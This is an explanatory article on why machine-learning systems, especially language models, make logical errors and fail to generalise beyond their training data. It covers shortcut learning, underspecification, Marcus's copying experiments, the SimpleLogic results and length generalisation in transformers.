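# Logical errors and brittleness in learned systems that reason beyond their training

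## What reasoning beyond training means

Engineers train a machine-learning system by showing it many worked examples and adjusting it until its answers match. The rules it learns this way usually hold for further cases of the same kind, but they may fail on other kinds. This problem has become more pressing with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because in 2026 these models can produce research-level mathematics and still get some elementary questions wrong.

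On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that he had worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, to produce 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Michael Rubinstein, who ran his own checks without finding an error, describes the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as found with Claude, so Alpöge and the model share the credit.

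The elementary failure dates from February of the same year. Opper, a start-up that runs a gateway to many companies' models, asked 53 models whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The question was a forced choice, and the correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Eleven models answered correctly the first time, according to Mynavi News in *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026), and only five did so in all ten repetitions. Models that answered wrongly typically reasoned that 50 metres is a short distance, so walking is more efficient or healthier. Of 10,000 people Opper surveyed, 71.5% chose to drive.

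In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are mostly smaller ones, or ones with extended thinking switched off. That probably explains a good part of the result, but not all of it, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was among the five with a perfect record, while GPT-5 scored 30%. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test made up of easy questions, that newer models still have such failures.

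### How the systems learn

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which start at random values. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. This procedure can settle on any parameters that give a low loss, whether or not they follow the rule the engineers had in mind.

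Suppose engineers want a network to add three-digit numbers. There are 900 of these, from 100 to 999, and so 810,000 ordered pairs. The engineers draw 10,000 pairs at random and train the network on those pairs and their sums. The *training distribution* is the range of examples from which the training data was drawn, along with their frequencies. Here it is all 810,000 pairs, each equally likely. The network does not train on almost 99% of these pairs, but they are still in distribution because each was as likely to be drawn as any other. An *out-of-distribution* input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never, such as a pair of four-digit numbers.

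Language models learn from text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions. It computes a weight for every earlier token and adds up the tokens' lists in proportion to those weights. When the model adds two numbers, for example, attention lets it combine their units digits. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

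A *reasoning model* is a language model that has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and the training raises the probability of the attempts that ended in a right answer. Such a model writes a long *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps before the answer. The further training also adds the developers' chosen problems and the model's own attempts at them to the training distribution.

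### The guarantee, and the assumption behind it

Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when learning from examples works, has a standard result about new cases. Let D be the training distribution and let the n training examples be independent draws from it. Let H be the set of rules that the system could learn, finite for simplicity. For a rule h, write R̂(h) for its error rate on the training examples and R(h) for its error rate on fresh draws from D. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

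R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

where |H| is the number of rules in H. The last term shrinks as the examples pile up and grows with the number of rules from which the system could choose. For the adder, suppose that H contains a million rules, that n is 10,000 and that δ is 0.01. The last term comes to about 0.03. If the network has learned a rule with no errors on its training pairs, then with 99% confidence it will miss at most about 3% of new three-digit sums.

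This simple version is too weak to be useful for a large network. With a billion parameters at 16 bits each, ln |H| is about 11 billion, so the formula gives no information until n is also in the billions. Theorists have tighter versions that use finer measures of the rule set than its size. For reasoning beyond training, the weakness that matters is that both the simple version and the usual tighter ones assume new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, because R(h) is an error rate *on D*.

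Ordinary addition and a rule that adds only the last three digits of each number always agree on three-digit numbers. They therefore have the same training error, the same error on D and the same guarantee, and no number of three-digit examples could distinguish them. But for 1,204 + 3,151, ordinary addition gives 4,355 and the truncating rule gives 355. The truncating rule is a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution for reasons that do not hold outside it.

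The error on a new distribution D′ can exceed the error on the training distribution D by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of cases. This bound is reassuring when D′ is close to D, but between three-digit and four-digit sums the distance is 1, its maximum, so even an error rate of 100% is compatible with the bound. Systems still often work outside their training distribution, for reasons the theorem leaves out, such as which of the many rules that fit the training data a given kind of network tends to learn.

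### Longer, recombined, changed

The adder can leave its training distribution in several ways, and the ways call for different abilities.

*Length generalisation* means solving longer instances of a task than any seen in training. A person who can add three-digit numbers can also add twenty-digit ones, though more slowly, because the procedure for each column stays the same.

A problem can combine familiar parts in a new way. Suppose the engineers had left every sum with more than one carry out of the training set. The network would have seen carries from the units column and carries from the tens column, but never both in the same sum. Adding 487 and 356 requires both. The units add up to 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 3 and carries 1; the tens add up to 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, which leaves 4 and carries 1; and the hundreds add up to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, giving 843. The numbers are no longer than those in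 training, and each step is familiar on its own. Solving unseen problems by combining familiar parts is called *compositional generalisation*.

The presentation of a problem can also change while the sum stays the same. For example, 487 + 356 can be written as "four hundred and eighty-seven plus 356" or as a story about two shipments of bricks. *Consistent reasoning* is answering correctly however the same problem is worded. *Brittleness* is a large loss of accuracy after a change that leaves the solution method the same. A system can be brittle to changes in length or combinations as well as wording.

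Answers are harder to judge when the rule changes. In base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, 487 + 356 is 854. A network that answers 843 has applied the base-ten rule. This is the network's error if the question specified base nine, because the network had the information it needed and failed to use it. If the question didn't specify the base, 843 was the sensible answer and the test was at fault.

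### Logical errors and missing knowledge

Some wrong answers come from missing knowledge rather than faulty reasoning. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 language models on everyday knowledge and reports that all 30 missed the same 362 questions, 4.2% of the set. One asks for the colour of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer. A model that doesn't know the colour cannot work it out. A *logical error*, by contrast, is a conclusion that does not follow from the information given. Failing the car-wash question is a logical error, because the only knowledge it requires is that a car wash washes the cars that are there, and it is hard to believe that GPT-5 lacked that.

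Flawed mathematics problems give a clearer case, because everything needed is in the problem statement. A group of 64 mathematicians wrote a benchmark, SOOHAK, that includes 99 problems with a contradiction or a missing assumption. A model gets credit only for pointing out the flaw. The error is to give a definite number as the answer to a problem that does not determine one. No model reached 50%, and the Qwen3 family stayed below 3%, according to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*. More computation helped models on the solvable problems more than on the flawed ones. The percentages are dated, because newer models have since replaced the generation tested, which was that of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

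A tester can often distinguish missing knowledge from faulty inference by adding the missing fact to the question and asking again. If the answer is still wrong, the inference is at fault; otherwise the model lacked the fact. Scoring only final answers can also hide errors in reasoning. In Opper's test, two models from Perplexity correctly chose to drive and would count as successes, but they argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them harms the environment. Mynavi News calls those grounds inaccurate, and they are also irrelevant to getting the car washed.

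*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a research survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), defines a reasoning failure more broadly, as any response that departs markedly from logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness, so a false fact can qualify. It classifies failures by the kind of reasoning and the kind of failure. The reasoning may be informal (everyday and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics, code) or embodied (about the physical world). Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and appear across many tasks, application-specific limitations are particular to one domain, and robustness issues are answers that change when a problem is altered in ways that shouldn't matter. These categories overlap, and the survey counts cognitive biases as both fundamental failures and robustness issues. Neither classification records how far a problem was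 from the training data. The models named in the survey run from GPT-3 to o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, so the survey is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for judging how often current models commit them.

### Once in four attempts, or four times in four

A language model usually picks its tokens at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two measures deal with this. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

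pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If a model answers a question correctly in 95% of attempts, its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, is about 99.999%. Its pass^4, the chance that all four are right, is about 81%, so nearly one in five runs of four attempts contains a mistake. The gap is much larger when the success rate is low. At GPT-5's 30% on the car-wash question, ten independent attempts would include at least one right answer about 97% of the time and would all be right about six times in a million.

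The right measure depends on the use. Someone looking for a proof that Lean can check needs only one success, because Lean can easily reject the failures. Someone who lets a model process invoices unattended needs every attempt to succeed. This difference partly explains why models seem brilliant at mathematics yet botch easy questions, since the mathematics is closer to a pass@k result and the complaints about easy questions are closer to pass^k. It isn't the full explanation, because most of the 53 models in Opper's test failed on the first attempt.

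The formulas also assume that a model has the same chance of success on every question, which is rarely true. If a model always solves 95 questions out of 100 and always fails the other five, its average pass@4 and pass^4 are both 95%. For a given average accuracy, the gap between the two measures is widest when the model has the same chance of success on every question, and is zero when it either always solves or always fails each one. A wide gap therefore suggests that the model can solve the questions but does so unreliably, while a narrow gap combined with errors suggests that there are particular questions it cannot solve.

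All such scores measure a model together with its *harness*, the program that supplies the model's context, tools and calls to other models. Opper gave its models no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually come before a user's question), and a different set-up might have produced different scores.

### When nobody outside knows the training data

Anyone can tell whether a problem is out of distribution for the toy adder, because the engineers chose the distribution, but almost nobody can tell for a commercial language model. The leading developers keep their training data secret, and the text runs to trillions of tokens. Even with access, a search for exact copies of a question would miss paraphrases, translations and problems with the same structure but different details. The definition also includes the word "rarely", and to count how often a kind of problem appears, somebody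 has to decide how similar two problems must be to count as the same kind.

Uncertainty about what was in the training data affects explanations of failure as much as claims of success. Felix Wunderlich of Opper suggested that the models had learned that short distances are for walking and had applied this pattern where it did not fit. This explanation is plausible and fits the wrong answers well, but nobody outside the companies can count how often questions like the car-wash one occurred in the training text. It would be circular to call the question out-of-distribution because models fail it. The question has also circulated widely online since February 2026, so if a later model answers it correctly, the question and its answer may have been in that model's training data.

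Using new problems partly avoids this difficulty. In the First Proof project, which The Indian Express describes in *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), mathematicians each contributed a question from their own unpublished research. This rules out a copied answer, but the ingredients of the answer may still have been in print. When researchers analysed OpenAI's October 2026 proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that people had toyed with much of it without putting it together. Such a proof is new as a whole but may well be familiar in its parts, which would make it an impressive case of compositional generalisation, though that remains a guess without the training data.

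Researchers have two main ways to get stronger evidence. They can take problems that a model solves, change the names, numbers or wording, and measure how much accuracy drops. A drop shows brittleness whatever the training data contained, but it does not reveal the cause. They can also train a small network from scratch on examples they chose themselves, as with the adder, so that they know exactly what its training included. It is unclear how far the behaviour of a small network on an artificial task carries over to a language model many thousands of times its size.

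## Wrong rules that fit the training data

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained neural networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. Each network had ten inputs and ten outputs, one per digit, with a layer of ten "hidden" units between them. A network trained on all 1,024 possible strings copied them all correctly. Another was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given a string of ten 1s, it returned nine 1s followed by a 0.

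The training data did not rule out this answer, because it contained none of the 512 odd numbers. A rule could assign any of 1,024 outputs to each odd number and still make no training error, so 1,024^512 rules fit the data. One of them is to copy all ten digits. Another is to copy the first nine and write 0 for the last. Marcus accepts that this second rule is a reasonable induction, because the last digit was 0 in every example. But when he informally asked adults, they consistently expected a string of 1s to come back unchanged.

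### Why the last digit stayed at 0

Training adjusts the weights, which are the parameters on the connections between units. For a connection into an output unit, the adjustment in Marcus's networks was

change in weight = r × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × a

where r is a small constant called the learning rate and a is the activity of the unit at the sending end. Outputs and hidden activities lie between 0 and 1.

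The last output unit has a target of 0 for every even number. Suppose that early in training its output is 0.6, a hidden unit feeding it has an activity of 0.8, and the learning rate r is 0.5. The weight between them changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about −0.058. Because the target is never 1, training on even numbers cannot raise any of the weights from the hidden units to this output unit. These weights keep falling until the output is close to 0 for any input.

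The adjustment to a connection from an input unit is multiplied by that unit's activity. The last input is 0 throughout training, so its connections keep their random starting values. When an odd number arrives, this input becomes active for the first time and sends an arbitrary signal to the hidden units, whose connections to the last output already produce 0.

By then the other nine outputs have learned to copy, but the formula for the last output's weights uses only that output's own target and value. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) grants that the outputs influence one another through shared hidden units, but argues that this isn't enough because each output must still learn its own connections from those units. In his simulations, adding hidden units or layers did not help, nor did familiarity with the digit. In a four-digit version, he added a switch input that determined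 whether the right answer was a copy of the number (on) or the number with every digit flipped (off). He trained the network to flip all 16 numbers but to copy only those ending in 0, and it still failed to copy 1111.

### Marcus's wider claim and the replies to it

Marcus got the same result with words as with digits. A network trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". He was arguing against the view that networks could explain human thought without rules that operate on variables. One such rule is "add -ing to the verb", which applies to every verb and gives a different result for each. His networks could represent these rules with the right weights, but he argued that they could not learn them from examples that left some units untrained. Because people readily extend such rules to words they have never met,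 he concluded that some part of the mind must work like a computer's copy instruction, which copies whatever it is given.

One reply is that people had information the network lacked. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that a network's inputs and outputs are distinct spaces, and that there need not be a single unambiguous identity function between them. On a printed page, people can see that the last input digit corresponds to the last output digit. In a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, nothing marks that pairing, and shuffling the order of the outputs would leave the learning problem unchanged.

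A network's architecture can build in the assumption that all digit positions work alike, leaving the network to learn what to do at each one. In *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018), an ordinary one-layer network trained to copy even five-digit binary numbers failed on odd ones, while a convolutional network generalised. A convolutional network computes every output digit by sliding the same small set of weights along the input, so whatever it learns from the fourth digit also applies to the fifth. The same design can learn to multiply by powers of two, which in binary means shifting the digits along.

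How inputs are encoded also affects generalisation. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) considers learners that must judge whether two symbols are identical. It proves that a broad class of them, including deep feedforward networks trained in the usual way, cannot do this for new symbols if each symbol has its own input unit. The learners generalise partially when symbols share input features. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) reports that larger hidden layers made no difference on a similar task, but adding units that directly compare paired inputs gave almost perfect generalisation from little data.

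Marcus had anticipated this kind of reply. He discussed a device that passes the digits one at a time through a single shared connection, and he considered it consistent with his view because he counted it as a way of building symbol manipulation out of a network. A convolutional network arguably fits the same description. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he concedes that engineers can build any number of fixes for the copying task but maintains that failures outside the training distribution are widespread. The convolutional result may well be compatible with his claim about the mind, but it contradicts the broader conclusion some readers might draw, that neural networks cannot learn universal rules.

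Transformers also apply the same weights at every position, and attention can carry a word forward from earlier in the text, so the 1998 argument does not apply to them directly. They can have trouble with longer inputs and with familiar words in new roles, but those are separate problems. A token that never occurs in training, however, is in much the same position as Marcus's last digit, because training only lowers its probability. In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus still regards reasoning as a core weakness of language models, but he relies on the survey by Song, Han and Goodman, which is too old to be strong evidence about current models.

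### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new cases from the training distribution. Its simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, an infected person passes the disease on at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference.

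Suppose the counts show growth of 0.2 per day. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit this equally well. The early curves coincide, but the first model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%. More early counts would not help to choose between them, so epidemiologists use outside information, such as how long patients remain infectious.

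Large networks have the same problem. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on identical data and changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. The wider spread is more informative here than the fall in accuracy, which is a familiar kind of brittleness. The copies had the same architecture and data, so neither can explain why they treated pixelated images differently. A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger image collection, was more accurate on the pixelated images, at 55.5%, but its copies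 also varied far more on them than on ordinary images.

Underspecified behaviour can also matter socially. The team trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

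In other cases, the training data favour a wrong rule over the right one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the picture, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the training distribution. For the copying network, by contrast, the right and wrong rules scored exactly the same.

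### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups both kinds of failure together as shortcut learning. In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. It could then guess reasonably well whether a patient had pneumonia, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

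In a toy experiment, researchers trained a fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network was accurate on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to chance when the objects moved to other corners, so it had learned location.

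A network of this type would take this shortcut because it can get the answer from a single weighted sum, adding up the brightness in two corners and subtracting the brightness in the other two, whereas recognising a star anywhere in the picture takes much more computation. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network's design prevents it from taking the shortcut. When several rules fit the data equally well, the one a system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning all the assumptions built into its design and training.

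Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts, because the correlations behind them are often real. Cows, for example, usually do stand on grass. In the toy case, however, an obvious fix is to include stars and moons in every corner, so that a rule based on location would fail. This suggests that a training set covering every kind of case might force a network to learn the intended rule.

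### A logic task with nothing left out

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* with a set of logic problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is kind" and "Alice is busy", and rules, such as "if kind and busy, tired" and "if tired, quiet". It then asks whether a statement, such as "Alice is quiet", follows. The standard method, forward chaining, is to apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat. In this example, the first round proves "tired" and the second proves "quiet", so the answer is true and the problem has a depth of two. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, with one to three conditions per rule and a depth of at most six. The wording follows a fixed template and only the stated rules connect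 the adjectives, so missing knowledge cannot explain a wrong answer.

The network was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. The team first proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. They proved this by choosing parameters by hand so that the first layer parses the text, each later layer performs one round of forward chaining, and the last layer also checks whether the statement in question is among the proved facts. They then programmed this network with the standard BERT's 12 layers, and it solved every problem up to depth ten.

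Next they trained ordinary BERTs on problems generated in two ways. In *rules-first* sampling, a program draws facts and rules at random and works out the answer. In *answers-first* sampling, it first picks at random which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both methods can produce every problem in the set, but with different frequencies. They generated 560,000 problems by each method, with equal numbers at each depth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get about 50% right.

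| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified answers-first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

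The last row uses a version of answers-first sampling that tends to create more alternative proofs. Training on both methods did not prepare the network for even this small change.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the failure to the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule can make new statements provable but never makes a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules have more true answers. Among rules-first problems, half of the answers were true when there were 38 rules, compared with 92.7% when there were 80. Because this pattern follows from logic, it will appear in almost any collection of such problems, but its exact form depends on how the problems were generated.

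To find out whether BERT used the pattern, the team produced a balanced version of the rules-first data. They generated about ten times as many problems as they needed, then discarded problems so that half of the answers were true for any number of rules up to 80. On the balanced problems, the original rules-first network's accuracy at depth six fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, so it had been relying on the number of rules. A network trained on the balanced problems did better on the answers-first ones, with 68.1% accuracy at depth six instead of 57.3%.

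Balancing therefore recovered about 11 of the 38 points lost between the rules-first and answers-first tests. The researchers attribute the rest to other statistical features that also predict the answer, such as the number of facts or the average length of the rules, but they did not show that these features account for all of it. Removing several features at once quickly becomes impractical, since balancing just one combination of three would have meant generating at least 56 times as much data. The researchers' conclusion that BERT "has not learned to reason" seems a little strong, because the rules-first network still scored 96% on answers-first problems of depth three. It may have learned a partly correct procedure and relied on statistical features for the deeper proofs.

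BERT had to answer true or false without intermediate steps. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) added the steps of each proof to SimpleLogic, so that a model could learn to choose the next inference instead.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A network's design can also determine what it does outside its training range. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input x and three such units:

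f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the network gives the correct squares, 0, 1, 4 and 9, and between those points its error is never more than 0.25. Above x = 2, however, all three units are on, so the output rises by 5 for every increase of 1 in x. At x = 10 the network gives 44 instead of 100. More units would improve the fit between 0 and 3, but with any finite number the output eventually becomes a straight line.

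In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that idealised two-layer ReLU networks of infinite width learn functions that approach a straight line in every direction from the origin, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In their experiments with real networks, predictions became almost perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range. Networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions all extrapolated badly.

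The same bias helps when the true function is linear and the training data vary in every direction. When the team held one input constant during training, the error outside the training range was much larger. This resembles Marcus's experiment, since copying is a linear function and his last input never varied. The team also tried units that square their input. Two-layer networks of these units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers of x. An architecture suited to the problem therefore helps, but choosing one requires knowing a good deal about the problem.

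### Accurate predictions without the right map or law

Larger networks can make good predictions even when their internal model of what they predict is incoherent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the models produced was legal, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them physically impossible. When the researchers forced detours at about 1% of turns, the share of journeys completed by a model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly all to around two-thirds. A model trained on random walks through the streets coped much better, probably because its data covered many more of the situations a diverted driver ends up in.

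In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately, then trained it further to output the forces on the planets. The formulas that a search program fitted to those forces did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A planet's path is close to an ellipse, so a network can predict the rest of it from its shape so far without computing any force. The test shows which rule the network carried over to a related task, but the original network may still have contained something resembling gravity.

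Networks sometimes learn the right rule. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the total starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and after much more training it also answered the remaining pairs correctly. The researchers examined its weights and found that it represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added the rotations using trigonometric identities, a method that works for every pair. But all 113 numbers had occurred in training, and each had its own token. If one number had been missing, the network would have had no examples from which to learn that token's place on the circle.

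## Inputs longer than those in training

Early experiments found that transformers could fail on inputs only slightly longer than those in their training data. In 2021, Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters on 15-digit addition, and none of them could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers, however, did carry over to 60-digit ones. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) reports that in 2022 Cem Anil and colleagues found that transformers failed on longer versions of certain reasoning tasks unless a prompt made them write out their steps. Drawing on this early work, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a larger model or more examples often makes little difference to length generalisation. These models are long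 out of date, but researchers are still working out why extra size and data did not help.

### What changes inside the transformer

Attention ignores the order of tokens, except that each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Most transformers therefore have a *position encoding*, which indicates each token's position. In the simplest version, the network learns a separate list of numbers for every position and adds it to the token's own list. Training adjusts the list for position 21 only if some training input has at least 21 tokens. Otherwise the list keeps its random starting values, much like the connections from the last input digit in Marcus's copying network.

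Some position encodings use a formula that covers any position. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by angles proportional to their positions, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance. Some transformers have no position encoding and get information about order only from the rule that a token cannot attend to later ones. A formula does not fully solve the problem of longer inputs, because a distance of 200 tokens is still new to a network trained on inputs of 20 tokens.

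A longer input also spreads attention over more tokens. Attention gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose the one token the network needs has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. Because e^5 is about 148, the needed token gets 88% of the weight when there are 20 others, 43% when there are 200 and 7% when there are 2,000. The parameters are the same in all three cases, but in the longest input the other tokens together get 93% of the weight.

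Finally, the network may have learned a procedure that works only for the layout of its training inputs. If each character is a token, digits with the same place value in "487+356=" are four tokens apart. A network trained only on pairs of three-digit numbers could learn to add tokens that are four apart. In "1204+3151=", matching digits are five apart, so this rule would add the hundreds digit of the first number, 2, to the thousands digit of the second, 3.

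### Addition with carrying

Carrying adds a further difficulty because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the two numbers. In 381 + 619, every column carries and the answer is 1,000. If the second number were 618, no column would carry and the answer would be 999. A language model writes the first digit first, so it has to follow the carry through every column before it writes anything, and longer numbers can have longer chains of carries.

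Random training sums contain few long chains of carries. A column whose digits would not produce a carry on their own passes one along only if they add up to exactly 9, which is true of one random pair in ten. The chance that six columns in a row all add up to 9 is one in a million. A network that takes the shortcut of checking only a few columns will therefore almost always be right on random sums, but it will fail on the rare ones with long chains.

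In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on addition. With sums written in the usual way, the networks did no better than chance on examples five or more tokens longer than those in training. Untrained positions cannot explain this failure, because the team shifted the training examples along the input so that every position was trained.

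The team then put a letter in front of each digit, so that 54 + 37 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7". The network could now find matching digits by their letters, without counting positions. They also had some networks write the answer backwards, as "b1 a9". By the time such a network writes the tens digit, the units digit is already in the text and shows whether there was a carry. Here the units digit is 1, which is less than 4, so 4 + 7 must have produced a carry.

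With letters labelling the digits, networks generalised to longer random sums whether they wrote answers backwards or in the normal order. The team also tested 50-digit sums in which a carry runs through the whole number. Most networks that wrote answers backwards got these completely right once their training included sums of more than 40 digits, while those that used the normal order failed. Networks using the normal order also succeeded when the team made long chains of carries as common in training as short ones, so their earlier failure came from the training data, not from a limit on what they could compute. The improvement in length is modest, since 50 digits is not much longer than 40, and ordinary text doesn't label digits with letters.

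### Programs that suit a transformer

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Each line of a RASP program takes a list with one value per token and produces another such list. A line can apply the same operation to every value, or it can imitate attention by selecting earlier positions whose values meet some condition and averaging the values at those positions. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

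Transformers can implement some RASP programs that are hard for them to learn, so Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version, RASP-L. Its programs use only small whole numbers. They can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving a position to find the middle of the input. Such arithmetic is excluded because position encodings that support it for 20 tokens may not do so for 50.

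A short RASP-L program can copy a sequence in which no token repeats. Suppose the input is "a c d b" and the program has written "a c" so far. It finds the c in the input and outputs the token that follows it, d. Researchers call an attention mechanism that does this an *induction head*. Networks trained on such sequences of up to 40 tokens copied sequences of 50 tokens perfectly.

This method fails on "a b a a b", because one a is followed by another a and the other two by b. The program would have to track how far it had got and look up the matching position, which takes arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. Networks trained on sequences of two repeating symbols did not generalise to longer ones. Marcus's binary numbers are sequences of this kind. His argument about a digit that never varies does not apply to transformers, but they can still fail to copy a binary number longer than those in training.

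Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer that has almost perfectly learned its training distribution will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, the task must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits it. In their experiments, transformers generalised on the four tasks with short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most common token, sorting, and copying without repeats. They did not generalise on addition, copying with repeats, or parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s). Variety in training lengths also mattered, since networks that learned to count on sequences of up to 60 tokens were nearly perfect at 150, while those trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise.

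In another experiment, which closely resembles Marcus's, the team trained a transformer to tell whether all of 20 bits were 1, using examples whose last five bits were always 1. It then correctly answered "no" when one of those five was 0. The conjecture explains this because a program that checks every bit for a 0 is shorter than one that ignores the last five. The researchers note that the result is specific to transformers and does not hold for simple feedforward networks like those Marcus used.

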